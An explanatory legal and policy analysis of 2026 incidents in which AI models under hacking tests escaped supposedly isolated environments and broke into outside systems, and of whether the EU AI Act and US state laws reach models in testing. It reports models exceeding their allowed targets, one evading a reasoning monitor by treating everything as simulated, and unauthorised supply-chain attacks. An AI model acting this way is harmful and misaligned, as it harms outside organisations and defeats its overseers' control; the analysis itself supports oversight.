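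A narrower rule could allow hacking tests only if they are cut off from the internet. This would have stopped AISI's test as AISI designed it. It would have done less about Anthropic's tests, because the company already believed they were offline, and nothing about OpenAI's, because its models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Such a rule therefore needs someone to check the isolation before and during each test.

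Some of the fixes would barely make the tests less realistic. Anthropic could have confirmed that the machines were offline and told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. AISI could have checked that each task had a legitimate solution. Since the incident, AISI has been building controls that limit a test to parts of the internet, and it now requires a specific reason for any internet access.

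Leaving a model's ordinary safeguards on is harder, because they may also block the test. When Anthropic ran the filters from its public models on the first three incident records, the filters flagged the records soon after the instructions, which described an attack. Testers have to turn such filters off to learn what a model can do, so the barriers have to be outside the model.

Monitors can provide one of those barriers, but not every kind works. Anthropic's new blocking monitors, which can stop an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI also monitors models' written reasoning, along with their actions and internal activity.

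On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI found this entirely in simulations, presumably while its riskiest live tests were on hold. The rate in real use might be different, but a regulator could learn from these contained tests that the newer model was worse on this measure without giving it access to anyone's software.

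Containment may not work forever. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. If a developer can't show that it can hold a model safely, it makes sense to stop both the test and the training that would make the model more capable. METR says companies should try to predict what a model will be able to do and avoid building one that their precautions can't handle. OpenAI did something similar when it held back its largest training run and used smaller ones to check its safeguards first. A ban on tests alone would let the company keep training and storing a model that might be just as dangerous, with less chance of discovering the danger.

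## Whether the EU AI Act reaches models still in testing

Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a company puts a product on the market or starts using it, but some of the models that broke into outside computers during tests in 2026 had not yet gone on sale. The Act has detailed rules for some field trials but exempts most research. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still covers a test that harms outsiders.

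### Duties that begin with a product

The EU AI Act distinguishes between general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained software itself. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as an interface and tools, so that someone can use it. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place a system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

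Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around these two events. Like other product laws, it suits toys better than AI models, because a model can reach other people's computers before anyone sells it.

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research, and this exemption can last as long as the company uses them. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model, but only until the company puts it on the market or into service. That work must still comply with other EU law, such as the rules on personal data, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

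Article 2(8) is sensible because, if the Act's duties began with the first experiment, developers would have to do paperwork for hundreds of prototypes that nobody would ever use. They might then run fewer laboratory tests, including ones that endanger nobody.

The EU amended the Act in a regulation dated 8 July 2026 but didn't change Article 2(8). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about two weeks later, so legislators hadn't had a chance to consider it.

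### Permission for a field trial

Articles 57 to 61 set the conditions for regulatory sandboxes and for real-world tests of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, lending and policing, and some products already covered by their own safety laws.

In a sandbox, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system under supervision. Article 57, as adopted in 2024, lets the authority suspend the tests, temporarily or permanently, if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, an arrangement much like Utah's.

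Companies can also run field trials outside a sandbox. Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the company to send a plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where it wants to run the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test is considered approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. American drug trials can likewise begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. In both cases, a bad trial could go ahead because an overworked regulator didn't respond in time.

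The company must also register the test in an EU database. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority first.

Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent beforehand. Under the 2024 text of Article 60, they can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. It must also be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. The company must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has.

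Police can run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. The London facial recognition trials would probably have failed that condition, because officers stopped people based on a match. A trial that searched only for volunteers, like the one in Berlin, would have been much more likely to meet it.

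The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* regulation (2026) took effect on 27 July and changed several of these rules. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* gives the new deadline for national sandboxes. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets countries allow tests of products such as cars and aircraft.

| Subject | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
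| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Field trials under Article 60 | Listed uses, such as hiring | Also some regulated products, such as medical devices |
| Field trials of cars and aircraft | Outside Article 60 | Each country may allow them under its own framework |
| Sandbox run by the EU's AI Office | No provision | Allowed, with priority for smaller companies |

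The aim was to encourage innovation, according to the recitals (the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons) on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

That delay may weaken the case for supervised trials. One purpose of a trial under Article 60 is to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and a company has less reason to check while it can legally sell the system without meeting them.

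Article 60 requires a company that tries a hiring tool on volunteers to have an approved plan, a time limit and their consent. It doesn't cover tests of whether a general-purpose model can hack, so it sets none of these conditions for a company that switches off an unreleased model's safeguards and tells it to attack a practice network. The hacking test could do far more damage to people who know nothing about it.

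### When a company uses its own unreleased model

Companies often use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines whether such use brings a model under the Act. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, published an earlier version and summarised it in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025).

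The Act arguably covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union", and the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't require outside users. A coding assistant that a developer gives its staff in Dublin could therefore be in service even if no customer can buy it.

The Act is harder to apply to general-purpose models still in testing, because it covers them only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo offers two ways around this limit.

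The argument Pistillo finds more persuasive starts from how companies use their models. To write code or run experiments, a model needs software, computing power and access to files, and adding these makes it part of a system. When a company has built its own model into its own system and puts that system into service for its staff, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", according to Recital 97.

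The other route is to read "placing on the market" more broadly. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. An EU law on deforestation uses the same phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. If the phrase means the same in the AI Act, a developer could place a model on the market by giving it to its own employees. But then placing something on the market would hardly differ from putting it into service, and lawmakers presumably intended the two terms to have different meanings.

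Recital 97 also contains the best arguments against covering internal models. It states that:

- the duties for general-purpose models begin once the models are on the market
- the definition of such a model leaves out those used before that point only for research, development and prototyping, an exception that also appears in Article 3(63)
- the duties don't apply to a company's own model if it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights

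The last exception may be narrower than it looks. If a model writes much of the code for a company's next product, a regulator could argue that it is essential to that product. If the model breaks into a stranger's database, the break-in may well affect people's rights. But nobody would know until after the break-in that the company should have assessed the risk.

Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised AI but not its internal use of the most capable models. This is a reasonable point about the law's purpose, but lawmakers may have accepted the inconsistency, since they gave general-purpose models lighter duties in other ways. A court could also be reluctant to extend the law so far on the basis of a recital, which can help interpret a law but can't override it.

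The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) probably wouldn't help a company that used its main model internally. It covers only models developed specifically for scientific research, and Recital 25 treats research aimed at a product differently. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a definition from an EU law on chemicals, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. The chemicals law puts research on a new product or on scaling up production in a separate category.

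The closest AI equivalent to small-scale scientific work might be a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault. But size is not a reliable way to tell research from product development, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is still a research project.

### The Commission's whole-lifecycle view

The European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, takes a broader view of when duties apply. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers that the most capable models might pose, including loss of human control. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin when the main pre-training run starts, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, and to end when the model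 is retired.

This goes further back than internal deployment, to a time when the model may not yet be useful to anyone. The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also covers risks both during development and after release. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta hasn't, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

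This view is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). If duties apply from the first day of training, it isn't obvious what the exclusion for research and testing still excludes.

One interpretation is that the duties apply retrospectively. A company can experiment freely while a model is in the laboratory, but once it puts the model on the EU market, the Commission can ask whether it assessed and reduced the model's risks during development. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe would then have a reason to test it carefully from the beginning, even though the AI Office might not be able to act until later.

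That answer doesn't work for a model that never reaches the market. The Act defines a model's provider as someone who develops it and places it on the market, so a model that stays in the laboratory may have no provider to hold responsible. Pistillo treats whether the Act covers such a model as a separate question from whether its duties apply to a marketed model before its release.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a partial solution by treating later versions that a developer builds from the same pre-training run as one model. An unreleased research version could therefore count as part of a product already on sale. But the newest generation of models, which is the most likely to surprise its developers, usually begins with a new pre-training run.

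The Commission already seems to read the Act as requiring reports of some test incidents, though a court might read it differently. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act requires.

### One break-in under three readings

Suppose a Californian company tests a new model's hacking ability on what it believes is an isolated network, and the model breaks into a hospital's booking system in Lyon. Whether the company had duties under the Act for that model at the time depends on the reading and on what else the company has done with the model:

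| Status of the model | Duties begin at public release | Duties begin at internal use | Duties cover a marketed model's whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In use by staff in Dublin, and on sale in the EU later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Used only in tests, and on sale in the EU later | No | No | Yes |
| Used only in tests, and never on sale | No | No | Doubtful |

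The answers in the top row are all the same because Article 2(8) protects only work done before a product reaches the market. A company can't use it to defend a careless test of a model it already sells. The AI Office would therefore need to know when each model in an incident first became available in Europe. Anthropic's incidents involved several models, so the answer might differ between them.

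In the second row, location matters as well as timing. The argument from internal use would be much weaker if all the staff using the model were in California and nobody in Europe used its output.

The bottom row is the most worrying. If the break-in persuades the company that its model is too dangerous to sell, not releasing it is the right decision, but that decision also weakens the EU's legal claim over the test, and the company can keep the model for its own use. If staff in the EU then start using it in a working system, the internal-use reading would cover the model from that point, but not the earlier test.

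A lawyer might argue instead that the break-in turned a laboratory test into a real-world one, so the company lost its exemption. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the exemption would apply when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

The Act's definition of real-world testing makes this argument hard to support. Such a test takes place outside a laboratory or simulation, uses a system for its intended purpose, and aims to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Californian company meant its test to stay inside a simulation and wasn't trying to learn anything from the hospital. A test with deliberate internet access would fit the definition better, but a hacking exercise still isn't meant to check that a product complies with the Act.

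Even if the company lost the exemption, the Act would apply to the model only if another provision covered it. Article 2(8) excludes certain activities from the Act, and an exception to that exclusion doesn't itself impose duties on the activities that are no longer excluded.

On the narrow reading, then, the Act restricts accidental field trials less than planned ones. A company has to protect patients if it asks permission to test a medical system on them, but if it lets a model escape by mistake, it can argue that it was only doing research.

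Other laws still apply to the break-in. The hospital could sue, and French prosecutors could investigate the hack. A company may have a defence under the EU's Product Liability Directive if its product escaped without its consent, Gori told Soares. Gori asked whether a company should only have to say it didn't want the harm, or whether authorities should examine what it did to prevent it. The second approach seems much better for AI tests, because almost no company wants its model to attack a hospital, but some are more careful than others to check that a machine is offline.

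### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies about their models' break-ins. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July.

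Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office's first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. Stanciuc notes that the cases could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, so it had not yet formally accused either company of breaking the Act. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had reached any organisations based in the EU.

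Lawyers have objected that both incidents happened during testing, which the Act excludes. People familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the AI Office could use the break-in as evidence that a company had neglected its duties for a model the Act covers, without having to show that the Act regulated the test itself.

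This theory is fairly strong for a model that the company later sold in Europe, if the duty to assess risks applies to development. It is weak for a research model that stayed in the laboratory, unless the Commission can link that model to a released one or to internal use in the EU.

The penalties also suit products better than tests. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or have it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restricting sales may seriously threaten a company that depends on European customers, but it wouldn't stop the company from repeating the test. A model that was never on sale can't be withdrawn. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and switched to a different one.

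Pandit suggested that regulators specify the precautions they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such precautions would make the next test safer, while recalling an existing product might not. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office carry out on-site inspections and accept binding commitments from companies, at least for the AI systems it supervises. A binding commitment to isolate hacking tests, verified by inspectors, would be more useful than a fine alone.

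Some legislators and lawyers have asked whether the EU should change the Act to cover models in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs more staff, expertise and political support. He would rather discourage irresponsible companies with clear rules and fines than ban research.

The Act could be amended to remove the testing exemption when a test gives a capable model a realistic way to reach other people's computers. Extending every duty to every experiment would be a mistake, because it would also burden harmless tests. Under the narrower change, developers could still run offline experiments freely, but they would have to show that the experiments were offline. The amendment would also have to state that the duty applies even if the company never sells the model.

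### How California and New York treat internal use

California's SB 53 avoids much of this dispute because it explicitly covers internal use. Large developers of the most advanced models must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using those models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. When they release a new model, they must also publish information about it.

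New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Both laws require a review before extensive internal use. That requirement might not apply to a short laboratory test, but it would probably apply to months of use by engineers.

The California and New York laws cover internal models more clearly than the EU Act does, but they focus on more severe harms. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and will have to do so within 72 hours in New York. California's definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially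 greater catastrophic risk.

The break-in at the hospital in Lyon might therefore go unreported under California's law if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer. Neither state requires a company to get permission before a dangerous internal test. A developer mainly has to write its own safety plan, publish it and follow it, so whether anyone has to check that the test machine is offline depends largely on that plan.
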